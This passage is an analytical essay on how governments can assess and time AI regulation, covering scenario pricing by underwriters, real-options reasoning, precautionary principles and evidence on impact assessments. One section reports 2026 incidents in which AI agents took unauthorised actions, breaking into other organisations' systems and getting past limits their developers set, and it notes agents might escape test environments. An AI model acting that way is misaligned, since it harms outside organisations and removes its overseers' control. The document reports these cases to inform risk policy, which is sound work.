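*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to deal with dangers nobody has thought of. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates its yearly probability and cost. An agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it and orders another story.

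This approach follows an existing US exercise in which the government describes an imaginary terrorist attack to insurers and asks how much they would have to pay. In one case, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing north-east at 5 to 10 miles an hour. Those details let insurers count the buildings and workers they cover in the affected area. In one of the AI stories in *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent, gets access to a laboratory and contaminates subway cars in New York during the morning rush.

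The sum is simple. Suppose underwriters price three stories:

| Story | Chance a year | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on hospitals | 1 in 200 | $20bn | $100m |
| Long failure of a power grid | 1 in 5,000 | $500bn | $100m |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 50,000 | $5 trillion | $100m |

The expected loss is $300m a year. An analyst who relies on past events would leave out all of it, and one who thought of a third of these dangers would still leave out $200m a year.

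Separating the writers from the underwriters is sensible, because people tend to overestimate the probability of a story they have made vivid. The process could therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. Officials can also use the stories' detail to look for the step at which a rule would have stopped the attack.

However, underwriters who price an imaginary event never find out whether they were right. *Dark Speculation* allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero, so the errors make the total less precise without biasing it. That assumption is doubtful if the underwriters all share the same mistaken idea of what AI can do. The mathematics also assumes that the average loss is finite, which the dismal theorem gives reason to doubt. And the total is meaningful only if the stories do not overlap. If the same attack shuts down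 the grid and closes the hospitals, adding both losses counts some of the damage twice.

No list of scenarios can cover every possibility, and a long list may make an agency too confident that it has covered them all. The total is best used as a rough minimum for the expected loss, and the scenarios as a list of assumptions that others can challenge.

### The unauthorised actions of 2026

Real incidents can help to test such stories. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The damage was far below any threshold for a catastrophe, but the cases add to the record of smaller incidents and show that agents at leading companies can get past the limits their developers set and reach real targets. Underwriters previously had to rely mostly on experiments and argument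 to judge whether this could happen.

People who thought that step almost impossible should now think a catastrophe somewhat more likely. How much more depends on what they would have expected to see in a safer world. Suppose an official thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a decade, an average of 0.55%. If incidents like these are twice as likely when the risk is 1%, the official should now give that case a two-thirds chance, which raises the average modestly, to 0.7%.

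Officials also can't calculate a reliable rate from the incidents. They would need to know how many times agents could have done something similar, and how many incidents developers missed or didn't disclose. Some of the incidents happened during tests of hacking skills, which differ from everyday use. The rate will change as developers fix the weaknesses they found and release more capable agents.

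Even a perfect count of small AI incidents over a few years could not establish how quickly incidents become rarer as losses rise to $1 trillion, and the chance of a loss that large depends heavily on that rate. Suppose AI causes ten incidents a year that each cost at least $10m. If incidents become a tenth as common with each tenfold increase in losses, the chance of a $1 trillion loss is about 0.01% a year. That chance is about 3% if they become about a third as common, and roughly one in 3 million if they become a thirtieth as common.

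## Regulating now, waiting, or keeping the choice open

Evidence about AI's dangers arrives slowly, so officials have to decide when to regulate as well as how strictly. Cost-benefit analysis usually treats that decision as final. Gibson and Tang instead suggest treating an AI rule as an investment with real options, meaning chances to delay, expand, revise or abandon it once officials know more.

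The idea comes from corporate finance. A mining company might buy the land next to its mine and never dig there, but the right to dig is worth something because metal prices may rise. Governments hold similar rights over AI rules, such as the European Commission's power to change the AI Act's computing threshold. None of the assessments described earlier estimated the value of this flexibility.

Gibson and Tang also think policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the harm from AI could be "near-existential". They want officials to monitor how rules work, reopen decisions when new information appears, and reason more rigorously about effects they can describe only in words. They would also borrow from environmental regulation the idea of a standard measure of risk. (Climate officials, for example, convert different gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI has no such unit yet.)

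Caution and flexibility can conflict, because a cautious government regulates before it has proof, while one that values flexibility may prefer to wait. How much they conflict depends largely on how easily the government can repeal a rule it turns out not to need.

### An example with two periods

Suppose a safety rule costs $1bn per period and completely prevents a particular harm. Officials think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and they will find out at the end of the first period. If it is real, the harm exceeds $1bn per period, so they will then want the rule.

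| Choice | Cost if the danger is real (20%) | Cost if it is not (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| Rule that lapses unless renewed | $2bn | $1bn | $1.2bn |
| Wait, then regulate if necessary | First-period harm + $1bn | Nothing | 0.2 × (first-period harm + $1bn) |

Being able to let the rule lapse is worth $800m, because it saves $1bn in the 80% of cases where the danger turns out not to exist.

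Waiting is cheaper than the temporary rule only if the first-period harm is below $5bn. If the harm is $3bn, waiting has an expected cost of $800m. If it is $10bn, the expected cost is $2.2bn, more than even the permanent rule costs. The harm can be an expected value. For example, if the danger is real and creates a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe in the first period, the expected harm is $5bn.

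Officials can act on what they learn whether they wait or adopt a temporary rule. The choice therefore depends only on the first period, and on whether 20% of the harm exceeds the rule's $1bn cost. Flexibility is a reason to wait only if waiting preserves more of it than the temporary rule would.

The same theory can therefore support opposite advice when the harm is between $5bn and $9bn. Someone who expects any rule to be permanent compares waiting with a cost of $2bn and prefers to wait if the harm is below $9bn, while someone who trusts the government to end a needless rule prefers to regulate once the harm is above $5bn.

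### How easily rules start and stop

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) warns that rules are "more likely to persist than to be revisited", even when new evidence supports changing them. If a needless rule had a 50% chance of staying in force past its end date, the temporary rule in the example would cost $1.6bn, and waiting would be better for any harm below $7bn.

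But AI rules have not been especially hard to undo so far. The US Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule four months after issuing it, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before most of them had taken effect. A government may also drop a rule that it still needs. Suppose legislators might let the temporary rule lapse even though the danger is real, and the harm is the same in both periods. The permanent rule is then cheaper once the chance of such a lapse exceeds 44% if the harm is $10bn a period, or 4% if it is $100bn. Expiry dates therefore suit ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones.

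Introducing a rule also takes time. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it. If a government in the example needed half of the second period to introduce its rule, waiting would be better than the temporary rule only if the harm were below about $3.7bn.

The least realistic assumption is that officials learn after one period whether the danger is real. They would learn little about a rare catastrophe from years without one, so they would have to rely mostly on tests. Suppose the tests detect a real danger only half the time. After a clean result, the chance that the danger is real falls from 20% to about 11%. If the harm is $10bn a period, the expected harm is still about $1.1bn, so officials would renew the rule whatever the test results, and the option to end it would be worth nothing.

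### The argument for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) takes up the common complaint that technology moves faster than the law and argues that the widening gap is often a reason to wait. A regulator can hold its authority in reserve and use it once the problems are clear, whereas a hurried rule may address the wrong ones.

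He argues that the value of a rule includes its effect on future flexibility as well as its immediate net benefits. He is right, but he treats flexibility as something governments keep by waiting and lose by regulating, although a rule that actually expires also preserves much of it.

He replies to people who think waiting is too dangerous that the government already has tools it can use. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and adds consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, similarly argues that existing laws address most harms from AI, whether a person or an algorithm causes them.

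If that is true, the harm during the wait is smaller. Suppose the first-period harm in the example would be $8bn without any law, but existing laws prevent half of it. The remaining $4bn is below the $5bn crossing point, so waiting is better. The argument works best for fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, which agencies have dealt with for decades. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because recalls and lawsuits mostly come after someone has been hurt, and no developer could pay for $1 trillion of damage.

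Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". The 2024 proposal for frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department was a detection measure, and so are the incident reports that California requires under SB 53, so his argument supports adopting at least some rules now.

He acknowledges that waiting costs companies money because they don't know what the law will eventually require. If that uncertainty cost them $100m in the first period, the crossing point would fall from $5bn to $4.5bn.

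The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to use waivers, pilot programmes, conditional approvals and time-limited powers more often, so that rules written for older technology don't block new products. Governments could use some of the same tools to make a safety rule temporary.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on preparing for it. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will need years to build the capacity for it.

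The measures they propose include:

- reports to the government, and public disclosure of less sensitive information
- audits and government testing of models
- protection for employees who report dangers
- if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs

The two-period example shows why information can be worth paying for. Suppose the harm is $4bn a period. If officials will never learn whether the danger is real, their best choice is not to regulate at all, at an expected cost of $1.6bn. If they will learn the truth after the first period, they can wait and then decide, which lowers the expected cost to $1bn, so the information is worth $600m. By the earlier estimate, the Commerce Department's reporting proposal would have cost companies about $750,000 a year in staff time. If a period is one year, the reports would be worth their cost if they raised the chance of learning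 the truth in time by about an eighth of a percentage point.

Winter and Bullock describe the burden of that proposal as about five companies each sending an email every few months. Their description leaves out the follow-up questions officials would have sent, which account for most of the estimated 5,000 hours a year. The burden was still small, and Winter and Bullock say no AI company objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often.

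An if-then rule addresses a different problem, the delay in passing a law. In the example with a half-period delay and a $4bn harm, preparing the rule in advance would save $300m. Choosing the trigger is the difficult part. If it is too sensitive, the government regulates unnecessarily, and if it is not sensitive enough, the rule takes effect too late.

Definitions can also go out of date. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100m to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6m, though this is not quite comparable with the $100m threshold because a final run is only part of a developer's costs. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it faster. Winter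 and Bullock accept that giving an agency this authority gives unelected officials more power, and suggest limits on it and closer oversight by elected politicians.

They are less convincing about how much to spend. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" justifies its cost a thousand times over. Whether it does depends on how large the impact is. The $600m in the example is the most that perfect information could be worth, and a report provides none of that value if officials ignore it. Governments also have a limited number of people who understand frontier AI, so they still have to compare one measure with another.

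Winter and Bullock think people who want stricter rules should support these measures too. They probably should, but anyone who expects a large harm in the first period will not think the measures are enough.

### Learning from use or from tests

Economists have also modelled how fast society should adopt AI, rather than when it should regulate it. Their answers depend on how people find out that AI is harmful.

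*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models AI adoption over two periods, with weight *δ* on the second. AI brings a benefit *b* for each unit of use, but with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. People discover the damage only by using AI. If they adopt half as much as they could, they have a 50% chance of discovering it by the second period, and if they adopt fully, they are certain to.

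When society can easily stop using AI, it should adopt fully at first if:

*μ* ≤ (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*)

(The formula in the 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the line before it in Gans's proof gives a plus.) If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and both periods count equally, society should adopt AI if the chance that it is harmful is at most 40%. If people could learn nothing from using it, the limit would be 25%. Between 25% and 40%, adopting AI brings an expected loss in the first period, but what people learn is worth more than that loss.

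*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) recommends gradual adoption. Gans attributes the difference to its assumption that people learn about the harm as time passes, however much AI they use. He calls this "lab learning" because learning would work this way if researchers could find the harm in a laboratory. The table applies his model to the same figures, assuming lab tests detect a real harm half the time.

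| How people learn | Can they stop using AI? | Best first-period adoption if the chance of harm is 20% | If it is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | None |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 67% | 45% |
| From lab tests | Yes | 100% | None |
| From lab tests | No | None | None |

At 27%, the best policy ranges from full adoption to none, even though the benefits, damage and probability are the same. When people can't reverse adoption and can learn only by using AI, the optimist becomes more careful and the pessimist tries some AI to find out more.

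In the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt a technology more slowly when it progresses faster, if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong, so the information gained by waiting is worth more. They also find that one rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, because the best rate of adoption can differ between sectors.

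Widespread use is a poor way to learn about catastrophic risks. Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyber attacks, which people can observe and respond to. But widespread use might not reveal that an AI model can help someone start a pandemic until someone uses it to start one. If no one did, that would not prove that the AI couldn't help, although Gans's model assumes it would.

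Tests for dangerous capabilities are closer to lab learning. Gans notes that laboratory evidence is most useful when the test resembles real life, as it often does for drugs and building materials, and less useful when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Tests can also cause harm. Some of the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests.

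He also shows that when society can stop using AI, investing in harm reduction makes learning from use less valuable. In the example, if better defences cut the damage from 4 to 2, discovering that the technology is harmful avoids a net loss of 1 in the second period instead of 3. An assessment that adds the full benefit of better defences to the full benefit of better information therefore counts some of the benefit twice.

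Finally, the option to abandon a design is worth more if there is another to switch to. Gans cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor designs and the industry stayed with them. He suggests publicly funding types of AI that companies neglect, in case the dominant type proves harmful.

### The precautionary principle

The models above need a probability that AI is harmful, while the precautionary principle holds that lack of proof about a serious harm is not a reason to delay preventing it. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces the principle to West Germany in the 1970s, where it emerged in response to problems like acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. It has more than 20 definitions, which differ widely in what they require.

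The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment and calls for "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. Kaivanto takes "cost-effective" to mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. It could also mean the cheapest way to meet an objective, which is close to how the European Commission compared alternatives for the AI Act in 2021.

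The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists signed in 1998, is stricter. It does not mention costs, and it requires anyone who wants to carry out an activity to prove that it is safe. An even stricter version would ban an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur", which is a higher standard of proof than criminal courts use. In the two-period example, suppose evidence cut the chance that the danger was real from 20% to 0.1%. The strictest version would still keep the rule, although the rule would be worth its $1bn cost only if the harm were more than $1 trillion a period.

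*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle is part of general international law and that governments therefore have a duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. This legal claim is arguable but far from settled. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and European courts have applied similar reasoning to public health. But in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised a general principle of this kind. The Rio wording also only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, which is not quite the same as creating a duty to act.

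The practical argument is easier to accept: waiting for information makes sense only if it can arrive before the harm does. Vanuatu's ambassador made this point on behalf of small island states in 1991, answering "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when some governments wanted more proof of climate change.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strict versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids every risky step can forbid both acting and not acting. He proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. If officials can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, they may compare the worst outcome of each alternative and choose the least bad, while still considering the cost of the precautions.

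In the two-period example, at worst the temporary rule costs $2bn and waiting costs $1bn plus the first-period harm. Judged by worst cases alone, the rule is therefore better if that harm exceeds $1bn, whereas by expected value it is better only above $5bn. The worst-case comparison doesn't use the 20% chance, so the result would be the same if the chance were one in a million. That is a good reason to reserve the method for possible catastrophes and for cases where officials have no useful probability.

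Winter and Bullock make a stronger objection. Restricting AI in democracies might not prevent a catastrophe if authoritarian countries carried on, and AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Catastrophe could then follow from either restricting AI or allowing it, so looking at the worst case doesn't identify the safer choice. They prefer to rely on new technologies having usually benefited society in the long run. This is also weak evidence about extinction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

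### The innovation principle

Since 2013 an industry group has asked the EU to adopt an "innovation principle" alongside the precautionary principle. It would require officials to "fully" assess and address the effect of each proposed law on innovation. Critics saw this as an attempt by corporate lobbyists to cancel out the precautionary principle. Kaivanto thinks the modest versions of the two principles are compatible, because officials can err by blocking a safe technology or by allowing a dangerous one, and each principle reminds them of one of these errors.

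He compares the two errors using signal detection theory, a method for deciding whether an unclear signal means anything. The decision depends on the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology divided by the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. Officials should intervene when this ratio is low enough (a red light), allow the technology when it is high enough (a green light), and wait and monitor when it falls in between (an amber zone).

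In the first period of the example, wrongly imposing the rule has an expected cost of $800m, which is 80% of its $1bn cost. Wrongly leaving it out has an expected cost of 20% of the amount by which the harm exceeds that $1bn.

| First-period harm | Expected cost of wrongly regulating | Expected cost of wrongly not regulating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $800m | $200m | 4 |
| $5bn | $800m | $800m | 1 |
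| $21bn | $800m | $4bn | 0.2 |

In Kaivanto's model, there is no amber zone if science can't distinguish at all between dangerous and safe technologies. Officials should then intervene whenever the ratio is below 1, which gives the same crossing point of $5bn. Otherwise, the width of the amber zone depends partly on how good the science is. Kaivanto points out that people who don't trust the science will see no amber zone even if one exists, so each side will insist on a red or a green light according to its own view of the costs.

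The strict versions of the principles can't be combined this way. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. If one side accepts no risk and the other accepts no loss of innovation, an assessment can't weigh the risk against the loss.

Kaivanto sees regulatory sandboxes, where companies test a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while a regulator watches, as a practical way to use the amber zone. The limits keep the possible harm small enough for waiting and monitoring to make sense. These limits are harder to guarantee for frontier AI, because an agent may escape the test environment and a developer can't recall model weights once someone has copied them.

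*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments regulate new technologies adaptively by default, updating the rules as they learn. But it lists possible extreme outcomes as a feature that can justify special treatment. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, that could mean requiring tests before release and relaxing the requirement later, instead of adding it after an incident.

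### What an assessment would need to contain

Each approach would require officials to include information that the assessments described earlier mostly lacked.

| Approach | What the assessment would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Real options | The cost of acting now, later or temporarily; what officials expect to learn, and when; the cost of reversing each choice |
| Waiting | The harm expected in the meantime; how far existing law prevents it; the time needed to bring in a rule |
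| Building capacity first | The decisions that new information could change; who would make them; the trigger for any if-then rule |
| Models of learning | Which harms tests can find and which appear only in use; how often tests miss them; whether people could stop using the technology |
| Precaution, as in the Rio Declaration | Evidence that the harm could be serious or irreversible; a comparison of measures by cost and effect |
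| Precaution, as in the Wingspread Statement | The developer's evidence of safety; the standard of proof it has to meet |
| Sunstein's version for catastrophes | The worst plausible outcome of every alternative, including catastrophes that a rule might cause or fail to prevent; the cost of the precautions |
| The modest innovation principle | The products a rule might wrongly delay or block, and what they would have been worth |

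Much of this does not depend on the probability of a catastrophe. When the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, for example, it could have said what it would do if the standards were still missing in December 2027, and how long it would take to change the law again. California officials could name the test results or incidents that would lead them to recommend bringing back independent audits.

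A promise to review a rule is much less useful if officials don't say in advance what evidence would make them tighten or relax it, because each side can then read the same results as support for what it already wanted. Officials also need a budget for collecting the evidence, since the option to revise a rule has little value if nobody checks whether the rule works.

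## Do assessments inform decisions or justify them?

An impact assessment, like any information about AI, is worth paying for only if it can change what a government does. An assessment informs a decision if officials write it before they choose and different results would change their choice. It justifies a decision if they write it after choosing, to defend the choice.

Outsiders can't read officials' minds, but they can usually find evidence on four questions:

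- Did officials begin the assessment before anyone announced the choice?
- Could a sensible government have picked one of the alternatives they rejected?
- Did they treat costs and benefits alike, for instance by accepting rough estimates for both?
- Did anything in the proposal change after the analysis, or after someone reviewed it?

No single answer settles whether an assessment informed a decision. Officials can start the assessment early and still be biased, and a proposal may stay the same because the analysis showed it was sound. But if the answer to all four questions is no, it is hard to see how the assessment could have informed the decision.

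### When officials make the choice

*Impact assessments in the EU institutions* (2010), an audit by the European Court of Auditors, provides the best evidence on whether assessments come before decisions. The auditors examined about a quarter of the 404 assessments that the European Commission published from 2003 to 2008, and interviewed and surveyed people who wrote, reviewed or used them. They found that the Commission had generally decided whether to go ahead with a proposal before the assessment was finished. It used the analysis to improve the proposal's design rather than to make that decision.

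The auditors gave the example of roaming charges, which mobile phone companies add when customers use their phones abroad. The Commission first suggested controlling these charges through a "home pricing principle". Most people who answered its consultation preferred something else, and the Commission switched to another method during the assessment, but it did not reconsider its decision to regulate.

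The auditors still concluded that assessments had, on balance, been effective in supporting decisions. That conclusion is fair for decisions about how to regulate. But for frontier AI, the largest decision is often whether to have a binding rule, and the audit suggests that assessments are least likely to influence that decision. The audit is also more than 15 years old, so it is better evidence of a lasting temptation than of what the Commission does today.

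Some assessments come after the decision. In April 2025 the UK Parliament passed an emergency law in one day to keep a steelworks running. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025), the department submitted its assessment late and published it only on 22 January 2026, nine months after the law passed. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn reported in 2020 that US agencies had written some of their cost-benefit analyses after settling the final rule.

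### Whether the alternatives are real

*Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025) compiles the European Parliament research service's reviews of 143 of the 203 assessments that the Commission published between December 2019 and November 2024. About 79% of those reviewed offered at least three alternatives besides the baseline, but only 66% offered entirely realistic ones, up from 49% in the previous review.

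In some assessments, officials included the same measures in several of the alternatives. The Commission's own handbook warns against this because it favours the shared measures. For example, if all three versions of an AI law include a licence, comparing them can't show whether licences are worth having. In its 2023 annual report, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board similarly criticised alternatives that officials had designed to support the one they preferred.

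Whether an alternative is realistic is a matter of judgment, and the research service prioritized important legislation when choosing which assessments to check, so the 66% may not hold for the Commission's work as a whole. But the improvement from 49% is encouraging and suggests that officials can do better when someone keeps checking.

The UK has tried to deal with the problem by reviewing proposals sooner. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025) describes a new system in which the committee looks at the reasons for a proposal and the choice of alternatives earlier. This is sensible, since a reviewer who first sees a proposal when it is nearly finished can do little about an alternative that officials left out.

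### Whether costs and benefits get the same treatment

Anglmayer and colleagues found that the Commission quantified costs in 42% of the 143 assessments and benefits in only 26%. In the US, Cecot and Hahn looked at 167 of the largest federal rules from 2015 to 2018. Agencies had quantified at least some costs and some benefits for just 37 of them (22%), so nobody could have used the agencies' figures to compare costs with benefits for the other 130.

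Benefits are often harder to measure than costs, so a gap like this does not prove bias. The gap is more suspicious when officials accept a rough guess for one side and refuse to make a similar guess for the other. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, for example, the Commission roughly estimated companies' savings but did not estimate how many people would lose protection.

Reviewers can make the imbalance worse. In 2022 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board paid more attention to quantification, mostly of costs, because the Commission had promised to offset new burdens on business by removing old ones. In 2023 the Commission told the Board to pay special attention to competitiveness. Both are legitimate concerns, but officials who know that reviewers will check costs most closely have a reason to spend their time on them.

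### What changes after a review

Scrutiny bodies often object to the first draft of an assessment. Of the 143 EU assessments, the Board rejected 61 (43%) on first review, approved 63 with reservations, and fully approved only 19. The first draft of the AI Act's assessment was one of many that it rejected.

The Board then rejected five of the 61 for a second time. Under the Commission's guidance a second rejection is normally final, but the Commission went ahead with all five proposals. Its responses varied:

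| What the Commission did | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Revised the assessment and got approval on a third attempt | Equal pay |
| Published a separate document to answer the Board | Violence against women; companies' duties to check their supply chains |
| Explained its changes in an annex and its reasons in the proposal | Secure satellite communications |
| Departed from the assessment's preferred alternative to give countries more flexibility | Energy performance of buildings |

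In most of these cases, the Commission mainly improved its evidence or explanation. Anglmayer and colleagues describe a change to the proposal itself only in the buildings case, and they do not show that the Board's objections caused it.

In the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026), 95% of UK assessments ended with a green rating and only six of 122 with a red one, but just 70% were green when departments first submitted them. Another 28% initially received a notice of serious concerns, particularly about the reasons for the proposal and the choice of alternatives.

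Departments usually respond to these notices. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC provides greater transparency on government impact assessments* (2024) covers 35 assessments that received one, of which 29 were later rated green. This shows that review changes assessments, but it is weaker evidence that review changes policy. The committee rates the evidence and analysis, so a department can sometimes get a better rating by explaining the same choice more carefully.

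Trends in these ratings are also hard to interpret. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of government analysis has changed over time* (2025) reports that the share of assessments that received a notice rose from 18% to 40% in two years, then fell to 29%. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) gives the share of acceptable assessments as 41%, down from around 60% in recent years. Officials may have done worse work, the proposals may have been harder to assess, or the reviewers may have been stricter.

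When reviewers ask for changes, officials often make only some of them. They fully addressed the Board's comments in 43% of final EU assessments and partly addressed them in 55%. On a scale of 1 to 5, Anglmayer and colleagues rated the quality of the first group 3.7 on average and the second 3.3. The Board's advice may have improved the assessments, but careful officials are also more likely both to follow advice and to write a good assessment in the first place.

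About 71% of the Commission's proposals were consistent with their assessments, but this doesn't show whether the assessments informed the proposals. Officials could have followed the analysis or written it to fit the proposal.

### What American studies have found

Researchers in the US have looked more directly at whether analysis influences rules. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had made little difference. Jerry Ellig and colleagues reported in 2012 that analysis rarely if ever dictated a decision, but occasionally affected something important and more often changed smaller details.

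Stuart Shapiro, who studies regulation at Rutgers University, summed up the published examples in 2019: "when analysis and politics conflict, politics wins". Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, used the title of a 2009 study to call the Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of one air pollution rule "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis". Her study covers a single case, but the agency has unusually strong economists and the field has good data.

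Public comments may matter more than the analysis. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office reported that agencies had changed the text of 31 of the 51 rules it examined, most often in response to comments. The effects of comments and analysis are difficult to separate, since people can comment more usefully when an agency has published its figures. In the roaming case, too, the Commission changed its method during the assessment after objections from the consultation.

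All of this research probably misses some of the influence of analysis. The 143 EU assessments all accompanied proposals that the Commission adopted, so the sample excludes any bad ideas that officials dropped after analysing them. An American agency may also soften a rule before it is reviewed because its staff know what the reviewers will say.

Other evidence is not public. The Commission does not publish draft assessments, so even Parliament's researchers have to use the Board's opinions to infer what changed. They think informal coaching by the Board after its final opinion has improved many assessments, but nobody outside the Commission can check this.

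### What a late assessment can still do

Officials who have already chosen a policy may still write a better rule when they have to explain their choice. Commission staff told the European Court of Auditors that the impact assessment process required them to consider more alternatives than they had before. They were describing their own work and may have overstated the effect, but the auditors also found that the number of alternatives in the reports had risen.

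Critics can also check a published assessment. The Commission had probably decided to delay the high-risk AI rules before it estimated the savings, but it published the survey results, so outsiders can check how it reached its estimate. Opponents have much less to check when a minister announces a delay in a speech.

If an assessment states what a rule should achieve, officials can also use it years later to check whether the rule did so. Of the 143 EU assessments, 96% had plans for monitoring and 85% for an evaluation, but only 36% set operational objectives, meaning concrete results the rule should deliver. Without such objectives, almost any result can count as success. For a law on frontier AI, an operational objective might be that every covered developer has an outside test of its security within two years.

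Amendments weaken this defence. Hostert (2017), then a senior official at the Court of Auditors, warned in his talk *Regulatory Impact assessments and similar instruments* that after lawmakers amend a proposal, its assessment has "often little to do with the legislation as finally adopted". For example, anyone who evaluates the EU's duties on the most capable AI models will find nothing about them in the 2021 assessment.

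The defence of late assessments is therefore strongest when officials publish their assumptions and update them as the law changes. If they do neither, a late assessment may do harm, because readers can mistake a precise figure for the reason behind a decision.

### Whether a poor analysis could stop a frontier AI rule

If analysis rarely changes rules, it is also unlikely to block them. In 2024 a researcher examined each stage of the American regulatory process for points where cost-benefit analysis might stop a frontier AI rule. The researcher drew on published studies and interviews with three lawyers, one of whom had advised the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House body that reviews regulations.

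The agency that writes a rule has the first chance to stop it. But one of the lawyers said that cost-benefit analysis was essentially always an afterthought in the two departments where they had worked. The researcher could not judge how typical this was, and thought it might depend on the agency's culture and how many economists it employed.

At the next stage, the White House office can ask for changes. Susan Dudley, who once ran it, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during its review, and that the office formally returned fewer than 1%. Some of the withdrawals were for political reasons. The office has only about 50 staff, who can't hold up a rule for long if the president wants it.

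The office has more influence over narrow, technical rules that have a good analysis, and it often makes them stricter or weaker. The researcher guessed that fewer than 15% of rules have an analysis that good, though the share might be higher for AI. A rule requiring developers to manage catastrophic risk is probably too broad for the figures to point to a particular level of strictness.

Courts are the last obstacle a rule faces, and they strike down about 30% of the rules that people challenge, but mostly for reasons other than the substance of the cost-benefit analysis. Judges usually accept a debatable method if the agency gives a reason for it.

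The most relevant precedent concerns financial crises, which are also rare, very costly and hard to predict. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that made investment funds provide data to help prevent such crises. The regulator had not quantified that benefit, and the judges wrote that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, another former head of the White House office, has argued that even a $600m rule against financial crises should survive without a figure for its benefits, although he thought a break-even analysis would be better. The 2024 proposal to make frontier developers report to the government was a similar kind of rule and much cheaper.

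The researcher concluded that cost-benefit requirements were unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule. That seems right, but the evidence is thin because many of the judgments rested on the views of two to four people, and some on the views of only one. The legal position has also become less certain since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The ruling doesn't address whether an agency's analysis is good enough, but it may make judges less deferential in general.

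The White House office can also become stricter under a new president. In 2001, George W. Bush's first year, it sent 14 rules back to agencies with public letters explaining the rules' defects. It had sent none back that way under Bill Clinton. It returned four more in 2002 and no more than two in any later year of Bush's presidency.

The Commerce Department's two AI rules both failed after a change of president, and nobody had to show that their costs exceeded their benefits. This fits the general finding that politics matters more than analysis.

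### The four questions applied to AI rules

| Case | Begun before the choice? | Realistic alternatives? | Costs and benefits treated alike? | Changes afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act proposal (2021) | Unclear | Partly | No | Details, but not the broad approach |
| EU duties on the most capable models (2023) | No published assessment found | – | – | – |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI (2025) | Unclear | None compared | No | Yes, in negotiations |
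| UK study by Frontier Economics | Not tied to one rule | Several kinds of rule | No | No specific rule to change |
| US reporting proposal (2024) | Unclear | None compared | No | Apparently abandoned |
| US Diffusion rule (2025) | Unclear | No separate analysis found | No separate analysis found | No longer enforced |
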